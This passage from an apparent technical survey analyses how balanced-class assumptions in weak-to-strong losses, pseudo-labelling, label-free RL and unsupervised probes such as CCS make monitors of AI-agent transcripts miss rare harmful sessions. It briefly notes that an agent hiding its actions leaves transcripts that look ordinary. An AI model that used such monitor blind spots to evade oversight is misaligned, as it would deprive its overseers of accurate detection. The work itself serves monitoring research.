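supervisor's odds = R_w · π/(1 − π)

correct combined odds = R_f · R_w · π/(1 − π)

Multiplying the first two lines gives R_f · R_w · [π/(1 − π)]², which counts the base rate twice, once through each model. Dividing by π/(1 − π) would remove the extra copy, but the product loss omits this division. The omission is harmless only when π/(1 − π) equals 1, meaning the classes are equally common.

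At a base rate of 1%, the product loss makes the combined odds 99 times too low. In the example, a flag from the supervisor justifies a 14% probability of harm, or odds of 16 to 99. Suppose the student's independent evidence also justifies 14%. The correct combined odds are then 16 × 16/99, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a 72% probability that the transcript is harmful. The product loss instead gives the student a target of 2.5%, lower than the 14% justified by either warning alone. The half-batch rule makes the same assumption as the product loss but errs in the opposite direction, marking far too many transcripts as harmful rather than far too few.

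Dividing by the prior corrects the formula, but the student's score stops being independent of the weak label once the student trains on it, so each later target counts the supervisor's evidence again. Without the division, the product target is above the student's current prediction whenever w is more than 0.5 and below it whenever w is less. A student flexible enough to follow its targets would therefore drift towards 0 or 1 and end up with the supervisor's labels hardened at 0.5. In the running example, no calibrated soft label exceeds 0.14, so every score would fall to 0. With the division, the threshold moves from 0.5 to the base rate, and all 575 flagged transcripts would rise towards 1, although only 80 of them are harmful. One solution is to take the student's probabilities from before it has seen any weak labels and keep them fixed.

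In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain training but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. A geometric mean, which takes the square root of each probability before multiplying, did no better than the product. A possible reason is algebraic. With square roots, the base rate enters only once, which removes the hidden prior. But the target now lies halfway between the student's log-odds and the supervisor's, so the student stops changing only when it agrees with the supervisor, as in plain imitation.

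Burns and colleagues saw the product loss as practical because it treats each example separately. The half-batch rule has to compare examples within a batch, and they consider it practical only when there are few classes. A loss without such comparisons might be adapted to models that generate text.

### The evidence for the confidence loss

The main evidence comes from 22 public language datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar topics. Burns and colleagues turned each into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question became several examples, each pairing the question with one answer, and the student judged whether that answer was right. A question with four options gives one right answer and three wrong ones, so they kept equal numbers of right and wrong examples. They also balanced the classes in any lopsided dataset and in every test set. They trained each student for two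 passes over the data and stopped early according to its agreement with held-out weak labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. When the gap between the two models was small, the loss helped little or did slightly worse than plain training. The settings were tuned on smaller models and eight of the datasets, with GPT-4 and most of the remaining datasets held out, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gain.

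They also checked whether the loss worked for the reason they intended. It made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly on examples that the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed more with the true labels than with the weak labels it had trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting to the supervisor's errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using the true labels instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points for students trained without the confidence loss, but only about 5 points for students trained with it.

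Probably little of this gain comes from assuming equal classes. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing rule had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, although it made a significant improvement in a few settings. They made that comparison on balanced data, where the student's scores would split roughly evenly even without the rule. They also replaced dataset names with numbers in the plots to keep the datasets confidential, so readers cannot check whether the rule mattered most on tasks that were originally unbalanced.

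They knew that the rule would not carry over to other data. A footnote explains that half is a prior over the classes, and that in non-balanced settings it "should be computed explicitly from weak model predictions". The released code does this. Their list of methods that did not work includes two simpler losses that push each prediction away from 0.5, one based on the squared distance and one on entropy. These helped when they trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, but did less well than the main loss in full finetuning. They also report negative results with "the confidence losses" when the training data was highly imbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing procedure.

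That sentence is the most direct evidence on rare classes in the original work, but it gives no numbers, datasets or definition of "highly". The warning may apply only to the two simpler losses or to the main one as well. If it covers the main loss, it is hard to reconcile with the finding that balancing usually made little difference. The most consistent reading is that the warning is mainly about the simpler losses, which have no balance term and can collapse into a single class. Burns and colleagues repeated both the footnote and the warning in the conference version without adding detail.

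The precision limits in the table above follow from arithmetic, but they apply only to the hardened labels. These balanced experiments don't show how closely a real student would follow such labels after a short finetuning run.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor. It trained on the original 22 datasets and three others, then set four aside because every model scored almost perfectly on them. With α at 0.5, the confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the remaining 21.

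The auxiliary confidence loss won 16 of 21 comparisons, and a test that only counted wins would give a p-value of 0.013. EleutherAI's tests also took the size of each difference into account and gave weaker results, with a p-value of 0.135 for a paired t-test and 0.079 for a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values. The wins must therefore have been mostly small and some of the losses comparatively large. EleutherAI concludes that there is only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset. It adds that this is roughly what would be expected from the original results for models of this size, where the gap between student and supervisor is modest. The replication therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the large gains with GPT-4.

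EleutherAI calculated PGR from AUROC, whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy. AUROC is a sensible measure of whether the student has learned the concept, but it would not reflect the inflated probabilities that a wrong class prior can cause.

The team tried two other losses, and neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. The first has no balance rule. It replaces the hardened prediction with the student's unhardened probability, which turns the extra term into the entropy penalty of Grandvalet and Bengio. The second trains only on examples about which the student is still unsure, dropping any that the student scores further from 0.5 than the typical weak label is. This cutoff would adapt to rare harms. In the running example the typical weak label is 0.002, so the loss would drop only transcripts that the student scores below 0.002 or above 0.998.

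### Later variants

Researchers have since used the loss in other settings, sometimes with a different threshold. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) replaces the hardened label with the student's predicted class. With two classes, this amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5, because the predicted class is the more probable one. A fixed threshold removes the quota of positives, but the student can collapse when harms are rare. In the running example, a student that has learned calibrated soft labels during the warm-up gives no transcript a probability above 0.14, so every hardened label is 0. At a weight of 0.5, the loss then weakens the supervisor's warning by lowering the target for a flagged transcript from 0.14 to 0.07.

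*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) applies a confidence loss to 700,000 pairs of videos, in three rounds of training, to predict which video in each pair looks better. The loss is meant to reinforce the student's confident predictions, particularly where they differ from the noisy weak labels. An assumption of equal classes suits comparisons like these. Swapping the two videos reverses the label, so putting each pair in random order makes the true share of each label one half. The same is true of pairs of chatbot replies. Yet Burns and colleagues wrote, when they announced their results, that the confidence loss still didn't work on the preference data behind ChatGPT, so a correct class prior is evidently not enough to make the method succeed.

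Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, offer a theoretical argument for confidence. They bound the student's expected error by the supervisor's error, minus the disagreement between the two, plus a remainder. For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that a student with low-entropy predictions is more likely to beat its supervisor. They also recommend adding reverse cross-entropy, in which the prediction and the label trade places:

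−[ f ln w + (1 − f) ln(1 − w) ]

In their experiments, combining reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy consistently improved the student. They show that the reverse form is less sensitive to a supervisor's uncertainty. This is because the loss is linear in f, with a slope of minus the log-odds of the weak label. At w = 0.5 the slope is 0, so a supervisor that is guessing has no influence on the student through this loss.

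The same slope contains a threshold, because reverse cross-entropy pushes f towards 1 when w is above 0.5 and towards 0 when w is below 0.5. On a balanced task with calibrated labels, this means following the supervisor's best guess. When harm is rare, even a strong warning may fall short of 0.5. If the two kinds of cross-entropy have equal weight, a weak label of 0.14 makes the loss lowest at a prediction of about 0.05. The formula contains no class prior, but it still disadvantages rare classes, as the fixed threshold does.

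Two of the methods AI agents devised in the experiment by Wen and colleagues handle class shares differently. One scores each training example by how well its weak label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, then keeps the best half with the classes rebalanced. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. On the 10,000 transcripts, selecting 5,000 with equal classes would require 2,500 harmful examples, but the supervisor flags only 575, of which 80 are harmful.

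The other method resembles a repaired product loss. It estimates the supervisor's true and false positive rates for each example, then uses them to calculate how likely the observed weak label would be if the example were positive and if it were negative. It multiplies these likelihoods by the strong model's own probabilities. The likelihoods contain no base rate, so the base rate enters only once, through the strong model, and does not need to be divided out. This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. If the two replies in each pair come in random order, the classes in that task are balanced, and counting the base rate twice would make no difference.

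## Pseudo-labels and self-training: how rare classes disappear

The auxiliary confidence loss mixes the student's own answers with the weak labels in every batch. Self-training relies far more heavily on the model's answers. The model labels new examples, trains on those labels, then labels the next set. If the way it picks labels contains a class prior, that prior affects the labels again in every round.

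### Predict, select, retrain

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) traces self-training to papers from 1965 and 1975, and the term "pseudo-label" to a 2013 paper by Dong-Hyun Lee. In self-training, a model trains on labelled examples, then predicts a class for each unlabelled example and trains further using these predictions as labels. Lee gave every unlabelled example its most probable class, however unsure the network was. Many such labels are wrong, so later methods keep only labels predicted with high confidence.

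The best known of these later methods is *FixMatch* (2020), which classifies images. It makes two copies of each unlabelled picture, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted. The prediction for the slightly altered copy supplies the pseudo-label, and the network learns to give the same answer for the distorted copy. It does so only if the highest predicted probability reaches a cutoff τ, an idea that, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022), came from a slightly earlier method called UDA. For a batch of n unlabelled pictures the loss is

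(1/n) Σ 1[highest probability ≥ τ] · CE(pseudo-label, prediction for the distorted copy)

The bracketed term is 1 when the prediction's confidence reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise, so pictures with less confident predictions add nothing to the loss. A common cutoff is 0.95. FixMatch also adds the usual cross-entropy on the labelled examples.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* that pseudo-labelling methods commonly assume balanced classes. In FixMatch, this assumption enters through the confidence cutoff, even though the loss has no term for class shares.

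### One cutoff, two standards of evidence

As with the product loss, let R be the strength of the evidence in a transcript, so that the odds of harm are R times the base-rate odds. A 95% cutoff requires odds of at least 19 to 1 in favour of the predicted class.

With balanced classes, a transcript gets a harmful label if R is at least 19 and a harmless label if R is at most 1/19. At a base rate of 1%, these thresholds rise to 1,881 (19 × 99) and about 5.2 (99/19). A transcript that looks five times more typical of harmful sessions than of harmless ones therefore gets a confident harmless label.

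To see how many transcripts this affects, suppose a model gives each transcript a score. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and harmful scores one with mean +1, both with a variance of 1. For these distributions ln R is twice the score, so if the model is calibrated and 1% of transcripts are harmful, then

log-odds of harm = 2 × score − 4.60

The 95% cutoff corresponds to log-odds of ±2.94. A transcript gets a harmful label if its score is above 3.77 and a harmless label if it is below 0.83. Only 0.28% of harmful transcripts score above 3.77, while 43% score below 0.83. The remaining 57% get no label.

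Of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, the model labels an average of 0.3 as harmful and 9,607 as harmless, so the harmful share of the labels falls from 1% to 0.003%. In three datasets out of four, no transcript gets a harmful label. The labels still look excellent because only 43 of the 9,607 harmless labels are wrong, an error rate below half a percent. But those 43 transcripts are nearly half of all the harmful ones.

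The same rule causes no problem when the classes are balanced. The two score limits are then −1.47 and 1.47. In each class, 32% of transcripts get a correct label and 0.7% get a wrong one, so half of the selected transcripts are still labeled harmful.

If the model weighs the evidence as before in the next round but takes its class prior from the new labels, its prior for the harmful class is 0.003%, and 99.7% of harmful transcripts get a confident harmless label. FixMatch keeps labelled examples in its loss, which slows this down if they include enough harmful ones.

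Real networks are often over-confident, which lets more examples past the cutoff. If a model doubles every log-odds, the share of harmful transcripts that get a correct label in the first round rises from 0.28% to 2.1%, but the share that get a wrong one rises from 43% to 71%. Raising the cutoff doesn't help either. With a calibrated model and a 99% cutoff, fewer harmful transcripts get a wrong label (16%), but the harmful share of the labels falls to 0.0002%.

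An engineer who notices the missing class might instead select equal numbers of the most confident examples from each class. This makes the class prior one half. The table shows both rules applied to the 10,000 transcripts.

| Selection rule | Labelled harmful | Of these, truly harmful | Labelled harmless | Harmful share of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% cutoff for both classes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9,607 | 0.003% |
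| 10 most confident per class | 10 | 7 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 most confident per class | 100 | 32 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 most confident per class | 1,000 | 75 | 1,000 | 50% |

Taking ten transcripts per class gives fairly clean labels but very few. Taking a thousand per class leaves 925 ordinary transcripts labeled harmful, and training on those teaches the model that ordinary transcripts are harmful. If the selected labels were all correct, subtracting about 4.60 from every log-odds after training would roughly correct the inflated prior. The correction is only approximate because the selected transcripts are extreme cases, and it doesn't undo what the model has learned from wrong labels.

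### Why the intercept goes wrong

The example above covers one or two rounds of selection. Takahashi analysed many rounds and found that imbalance does damage even without a cutoff.

Takahashi's data come from two round Gaussian clusters in a very high-dimensional space. A linear classifier trains on labelled data in the first round only. In each later round, the current classifier labels a new batch of unlabelled data, and a new classifier trains on those labels alone. A penalty keeps the weights small but does not apply to the intercept. He derived the results with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, and they agreed well with simulations.

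With balanced classes and many rounds, self-training did almost as well as ordinary training on the same amount of data with true labels. With imbalanced classes, it improved on the initial classifier but fell well short of training on true labels, even after Takahashi tuned the penalty and a confidence cutoff. The cutoff helped mainly when there were few rounds. A persistent gap appeared even when the smaller class made up 49.5% of the data.

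With a small penalty and soft pseudo-labels, each round changes the classifier only slightly, and the direction of the boundary gradually approaches the best possible one whatever the class balance. The boundary's position can still go wrong. The penalty shrinks the weights a little in every round, and soft pseudo-labels don't restore them because they train the new classifier only to reproduce the old one's scores. The intercept doesn't shrink, so after many rounds it can dominate the score, and the classifier gives nearly every example the same class.

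For squared-error loss without a cutoff, Takahashi solved the process exactly. Let B be the intercept, and let the typical harmful transcript score B + m and the typical harmless one B − m, where a score above 0 means harmful. If the penalty is very small, then after time t

m = m₀ e^(−t/τₘ)

B = B₀ + (2π − 1) m₀ (1 − e^(−t/τₘ))

where m₀ and B₀ are the starting values, π is the base rate and τₘ sets the pace. The average score over all transcripts is B + (2π − 1)m. Putting in the two formulas gives B₀ + (2π − 1)m₀, which doesn't depend on t. The average score stays fixed while the individual scores draw closer to it.

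Suppose m₀ = 1, B₀ = 0 and 1% of transcripts are harmful. The average score is −0.98. When m has halved to 0.5, the intercept is −0.49, so the typical harmful transcript scores 0.01 and the typical harmless one −0.99. Soon afterwards, the classifier labels the typical harmful transcript harmless. With balanced classes, the average score is 0, which is the decision boundary, so the typical harmful transcript stays on the correct side however small the weights become.

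A smaller penalty postpones this, but it also slows the improvement in direction. In Takahashi's imbalanced cases, even the best compromise had not brought the direction to its optimum after hundreds of rounds.

He proposes two remedies. The first gradually hardens the pseudo-labels by multiplying the log-odds by a factor that starts near 1 and grows each round. A transcript with log-odds of 1 gets a soft label of 0.73 at first, and 0.95 once the factor reaches 3. Harder labels push the scores apart again, which compensates for the shrinking weights. The second remedy fixes the intercept at its value from the initial training on labelled data. With both remedies, self-training came close to training on true labels even when the smaller class made up only 20% of the data.

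Takahashi did not test his remedies at base rates below 20%, which is far from 1%. He expects the initial intercept to be fairly good unless labelled data are severely limited, but 100 random labels often include no harmful transcript, as the constraint on transductive support vector machines showed. His numerical tests also gave the labelled and unlabelled data the same class balance, which a student that starts from weak labels does not have. In the running example the supervisor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and holding the intercept fixed would preserve that inflated share.

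### Imbalance from balanced data

Self-training can also lose classes that are not rare. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, with four labelled pictures per class. The pseudo-labels were highly imbalanced throughout training, especially early on. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also produced imbalanced pseudo-labels, even without further training. On ImageNet it assigned more than 3,500 pictures to one class, about three times the true number.

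Wang, Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that some classes resemble others more than most do. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes. Training on such labels makes the network more confident in them, so it becomes almost unable to correct the mistake. They also found that a higher confidence cutoff could make CLIP's imbalance worse. Raising the cutoff from 95% to 99% also worsened the imbalance in the Gaussian example, because the classes there differed in size. Here the classes are equal in size but differ in how easy they are to recognise.

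The two causes may combine in agent transcripts, because harmful sessions are rare and an agent that hides what it is doing produces a transcript much like an ordinary one.

To remedy this, Wang, Wu and colleagues keep a running average p̂ of the model's predictions for each class. Before assigning a pseudo-label, they subtract λ ln p̂ from each class's score, which makes the model less likely to assign classes it already predicts often. They also require larger margins for some classes. On ImageNet with 0.2% of the images labeled, the method raised accuracy by 26% over the previous best.

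The method requires no estimate of the true class shares, but it still favours an even split. With λ = 1 and a calibrated model whose average predicted probability of harm is 1%, the subtraction raises every log-odds by 4.60, which replaces the 1% prior with 50%. In the Gaussian example, the 95% cutoff would then select about 98 harmful labels, 32 of them correct, and about 3,150 harmless ones. That is far better than losing the class, but harmful labels make up 3% of those selected, three times the true share, and two thirds of them are wrong.

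Wang, Jia and colleagues studied data that were imbalanced from the start. They gave FixMatch a CIFAR-10 training set in which the most common class had 100 times as many labelled pictures as the rarest, although the labelled and unlabelled pictures together were balanced. FixMatch recognised a steadily smaller share of test pictures as the classes became rarer. On the two rarest, the unlabelled data made it worse than a network trained on the labelled pictures alone. Wang, Jia and colleagues cite Guo and Li, who found that a fixed cutoff favours the common classes and therefore adapted the cutoff for each class. Another method, CReST, picks pseudo-labelled examples of rare classes more often when it retrains.

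Lee and Kim (2024), in *CDMAD*, measure a classifier's bias towards common classes directly, by giving it a plain white image. The image contains nothing to recognise, so a classifier trained on balanced classes gives every class nearly the same probability, but one trained on imbalanced classes strongly favours the common ones. Lee and Kim subtract the white image's scores from those of every other image, both when creating pseudo-labels and when testing the classifier. They also drop the confidence cutoff and keep the pseudo-labels soft. Because the labelled and unlabelled data both influence the white image's scores, the correction can work when the two sets have different class proportions.

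Corrections for class imbalance aim for a low balanced error, the average of the error rates within each class. With 100 harmful transcripts in 10,000, one missed harmful transcript raises the balanced error as much as 99 false alarms. A monitoring team may want that trade-off, but it should choose it deliberately. The corrected scores also no longer give the probability that a transcript is harmful at a base rate of 1%.

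### Language models that vote on their own answers

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same cycle to language models that solve mathematics problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples several solutions and earns a reward for those that match a known answer. The label-free version instead uses the most common answer among the samples as a pseudo-label. Other versions reward the model for low entropy or high confidence.

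He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what this does to a single problem. A penalty with weight β discourages the model from moving far from its previous version. The best response to one round of majority-vote rewards is then

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three such rounds, leaving 3% for all other answers. Each step of real training moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, every other answer ends with a probability of 0. They call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. If the model gives the correct answer only occasionally, that answer disappears along with the wrong ones.

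They also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with low entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. It went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. On a dataset of about 17,000 problems, training with majority voting at first matched training on true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings delayed the decline, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination.

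Counts of distinct answers show the same loss of variety. In *JURY-RL* (2026), majority-vote training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model quickly reduced the answers per problem to a single dominant one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse in the same model, but more variety when the model was trained on true answers.

Harmful transcripts are a class that is rare across problems, which is different from an answer that is rare for one problem. The closest parallel to losing such a class is a model that ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to a difference in training signal. A network learns some things specific to each problem and some common to all of them, such as a general preference for one answer. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal,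 while the shared preference receives all of it. If the model is still undecided on many problems, a small accidental preference can grow until every problem gets the same answer. This is more likely with larger datasets because the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem.

In Ding's simulations of two-answer problems, the model's average self-assigned reward reached 0.999 after collapse, while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the base rate when both answers are equally common. On the 10,000 transcripts, the same collapse would give 99% accuracy and could be mistaken for success.

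Ding started from an even split, so only chance could favour one class. When 99% of transcripts lean towards "harmless", his equations imply a shared push towards that label from the first update. With the coupling strength in his main example, balanced data collapse at roughly 540 problems, whereas with a 99-to-1 split about 100 are enough for the shared push to outweigh a harmful transcript's own signal. This calculation uses his simplified model, in which every transcript starts with the same degree of confidence.

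Ding also tested a bonus for high entropy of the average answer, the same balance term that Bridle and colleagues built into their criterion. In the simplified model, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In a small Transformer, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a rule unrelated to the task. Ding warns that the bonus is unsuitable when the true answers are very skewed. He did not test a pretrained language model.

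*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives contrary evidence. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the parameter updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as those from true answers, after correction for sampling noise. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote did little harm by itself, and the wrong votes on different problems largely cancelled out. The majority was initially wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set, and after 20 training steps it was correct on 13 of them. The theorem of He and colleagues cannot predict such corrections because it treats each problem separately.

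Training on true answers still worked better than training on votes. On a test of 500 problems, the share with a correct majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues also looked for label errors that would not cancel out. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random did not change the direction of the expected update, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on answer length reduced its match with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

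None of these experiments used a yes-or-no task with a rare positive class, but the result on shared errors is a reason for caution. Wrong answers to mathematics problems differ from one problem to the next, whereas a monitor that misses harmful transcripts makes the same error each time, labeling them harmless. Every such error pushes the shared intercept in the same direction. According to Wilson and colleagues' analysis, errors with a common direction do not average out, no matter how large the batch is.

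## Finding truth without labels: probes trained on imbalanced data

Self-training relies on a model's answers, but language models sometimes give false answers even when they have the information to answer correctly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that instead looks for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. It uses no labels, so a supervisor's labeling mistakes can't affect it. However, the way it prepares the activations contains an assumption about class balance.

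### Contrast-consistent search

CCS turns every example into a pair of opposite statements, exactly one of which is true. For a transcript, these could be "Is this transcript harmful? Yes" and "Is this transcript harmful? No". CCS runs the model on both and records the activations at the last word, φ⁺ for "Yes" and φ⁻ for "No".

The activations in a pair differ because the texts end in different words, and also because one text is true and the other false. The final word probably accounts for most of the difference. To remove its effect, Burns, Ye and colleagues subtract each group's mean:

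φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺

φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" texts. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds an intercept, and converts the result into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ or p⁻. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

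The consistency term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence term penalizes this because it is 0 only if at least one of the probabilities is 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

After training, the probe's probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the probe answers "Yes" if this exceeds 0.5. The loss is the same if every answer is reversed, so it can't determine whether a high value means "Yes" or "No". Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both interpretations and reported the higher test accuracy.

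Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When a list of absurd answers preceded each question, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced the classes in every dataset. For direct questioning, they also set the threshold so that half the answers came out positive, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average.

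### What subtracting the means assumes

Suppose that along the direction the probe uses, the word "Yes" adds a to the activation and "No" subtracts a. Truth adds k to a true statement and subtracts k from a false one. For a harmful transcript, the "Yes" statement is true, so φ⁺ − φ⁻ = 2a + 2k. For a harmless one, the difference is 2a − 2k. With a base rate of π, the average difference is 2a + 2k(2π − 1). Subtracting the group means takes this average away from every transcript's difference, which leaves

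harmful: 4k(1 − π)

harmless: −4kπ

The effect of the word, a, has disappeared as intended. What remains depends on the base rate.

| Share of transcripts that are harmful | Harmful transcript's score | Harmless transcript's score | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2k | −2k | 4k² |
| 1% | 3.96k | −0.04k | 0.16k² |
| 0% | none in the data | 0 | 0 |

CCS answers "Yes" when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, that is, when the difference score is above 0. The intercept is the same for both statements, so it cancels and cannot move this boundary. The scores therefore average 0 on the training data, whatever the base rate. Chapelle and colleagues similarly constrained the average score of their support vector machines, and an average of 0 corresponded to a class prior of one half.

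The constraint prevents collapse, because a probe that answered "No" to every training transcript would have only negative scores, which cannot average 0. But the constraint places the boundary badly when harm is rare. If individual scores scatter around the values in the table with a standard deviation of k, the probe classifies about 98% of transcripts correctly in a balanced set. At a base rate of 1%, the average score of the harmless transcripts is almost on the boundary, and 48% of them fall on the wrong side. Of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, the probe would flag the 100 harmful ones along with about 4,790 harmless ones, for a precision of 2%.

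Anyone who knew the base rate could correct this by moving the boundary, as with a wrong intercept. Moving the boundary doesn't help if the probe has learned the wrong direction, which becomes more likely as truth accounts for less of the variation in the data.

In the extreme case where every transcript is harmless, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true. The final word then always matches the truth, so subtracting the means removes both. The same happens if every claim in a training set is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) expected this to damage the probes. Their post *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* adds that a classifier trained with a convex loss then couldn't distinguish "Yes" from "No" better than chance.

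When both groups have the same mean activations, the slope of a linear probe's loss, such as cross-entropy, is zero when all its weights are zero. If the loss is convex, no other weights give a lower loss, so the best probe ignores the activations. Even true labels wouldn't help if the training set contained only one class.

This model simplifies real activations. Some false statements may look more obviously false than others. Subtracting an average doesn't remove that variation, so a probe might still use it to find the truth.

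### The principal-component probe

Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler probe that needs neither loss term. It takes the differences φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻, finds the direction along which they vary most (the top principal component), and puts the boundary at 0. Its accuracy was 70.1%, nearly as high as that of CCS.

This probe has the same boundary problem because it uses the same normalisation. It also depends on how much of the variance comes from truth. In the simple model, that variance is 16k²π(1 − π), which is 25 times smaller at a base rate of 1% than in a balanced set. An unrelated feature that splits the transcripts evenly would then need to be only about a fifth as strong as truth to become the top component.

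CCS has a similar weakness. When harm is rare, nearly all transcripts lie near the boundary along the truth direction, where the confidence term penalises them. A feature that splits the data evenly moves every transcript away from the boundary, so it can achieve a lower loss.

### Probes that find something other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favor truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For any such property, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can represent every property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

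In one experiment, researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes read activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. The principal-component probe sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. Probes on a model finetuned to follow instructions were more resistant, but they also learned to predict Alice's opinion when the prompt repeated it several times.

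Farquhar and colleagues balanced their datasets and split the added words evenly, so truth and the distraction had equal variance. If only 1% of the answers had been "Yes", an evenly split distraction would have had 25 times the variance of truth, as described above.

They also found that CCS and the principal-component probe agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would explain, which suggests that the consistency term contributes little. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports that probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because choosing the better of the two labelings uses information from the test labels. CCS was still clearly better than random probes. But Roger found at least 20 probes, all at right angles to one another, that were about as accurate as the original, so low loss and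 high accuracy don't identify one direction as the model's representation of truth.

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they applied this method to mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions at random. The method also makes the balance assumption stricter, because a cluster of only harmless transcripts loses the truth signal even if the whole dataset is balanced.

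The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods Canavan and colleagues tested by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than 2 points, presumably because models represent tense less prominently. They also tested whether the methods could tell if real political statements were factually correct. Every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, except for a combination of many principal-component probes.

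### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions rather than its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It maximises

m · Σ ln P(label | example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where m is a weight and P is the probability a pretrained model gives to a label after reading the other examples with their labels. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest.

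ICM starts by labelling a few examples at random, typically eight. It then picks another example, gives it the model's most probable label, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new label if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps a label that lowers the score, which helps the search escape poor solutions.

Like entropy minimization, this can collapse, because labels are easy to predict when they are all the same. Wen, Ankner and colleagues prevent this with simple logical rules. In comparisons of chatbot replies, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without these rules, the labels almost always collapsed into one class on a chat dataset, but rarely did on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

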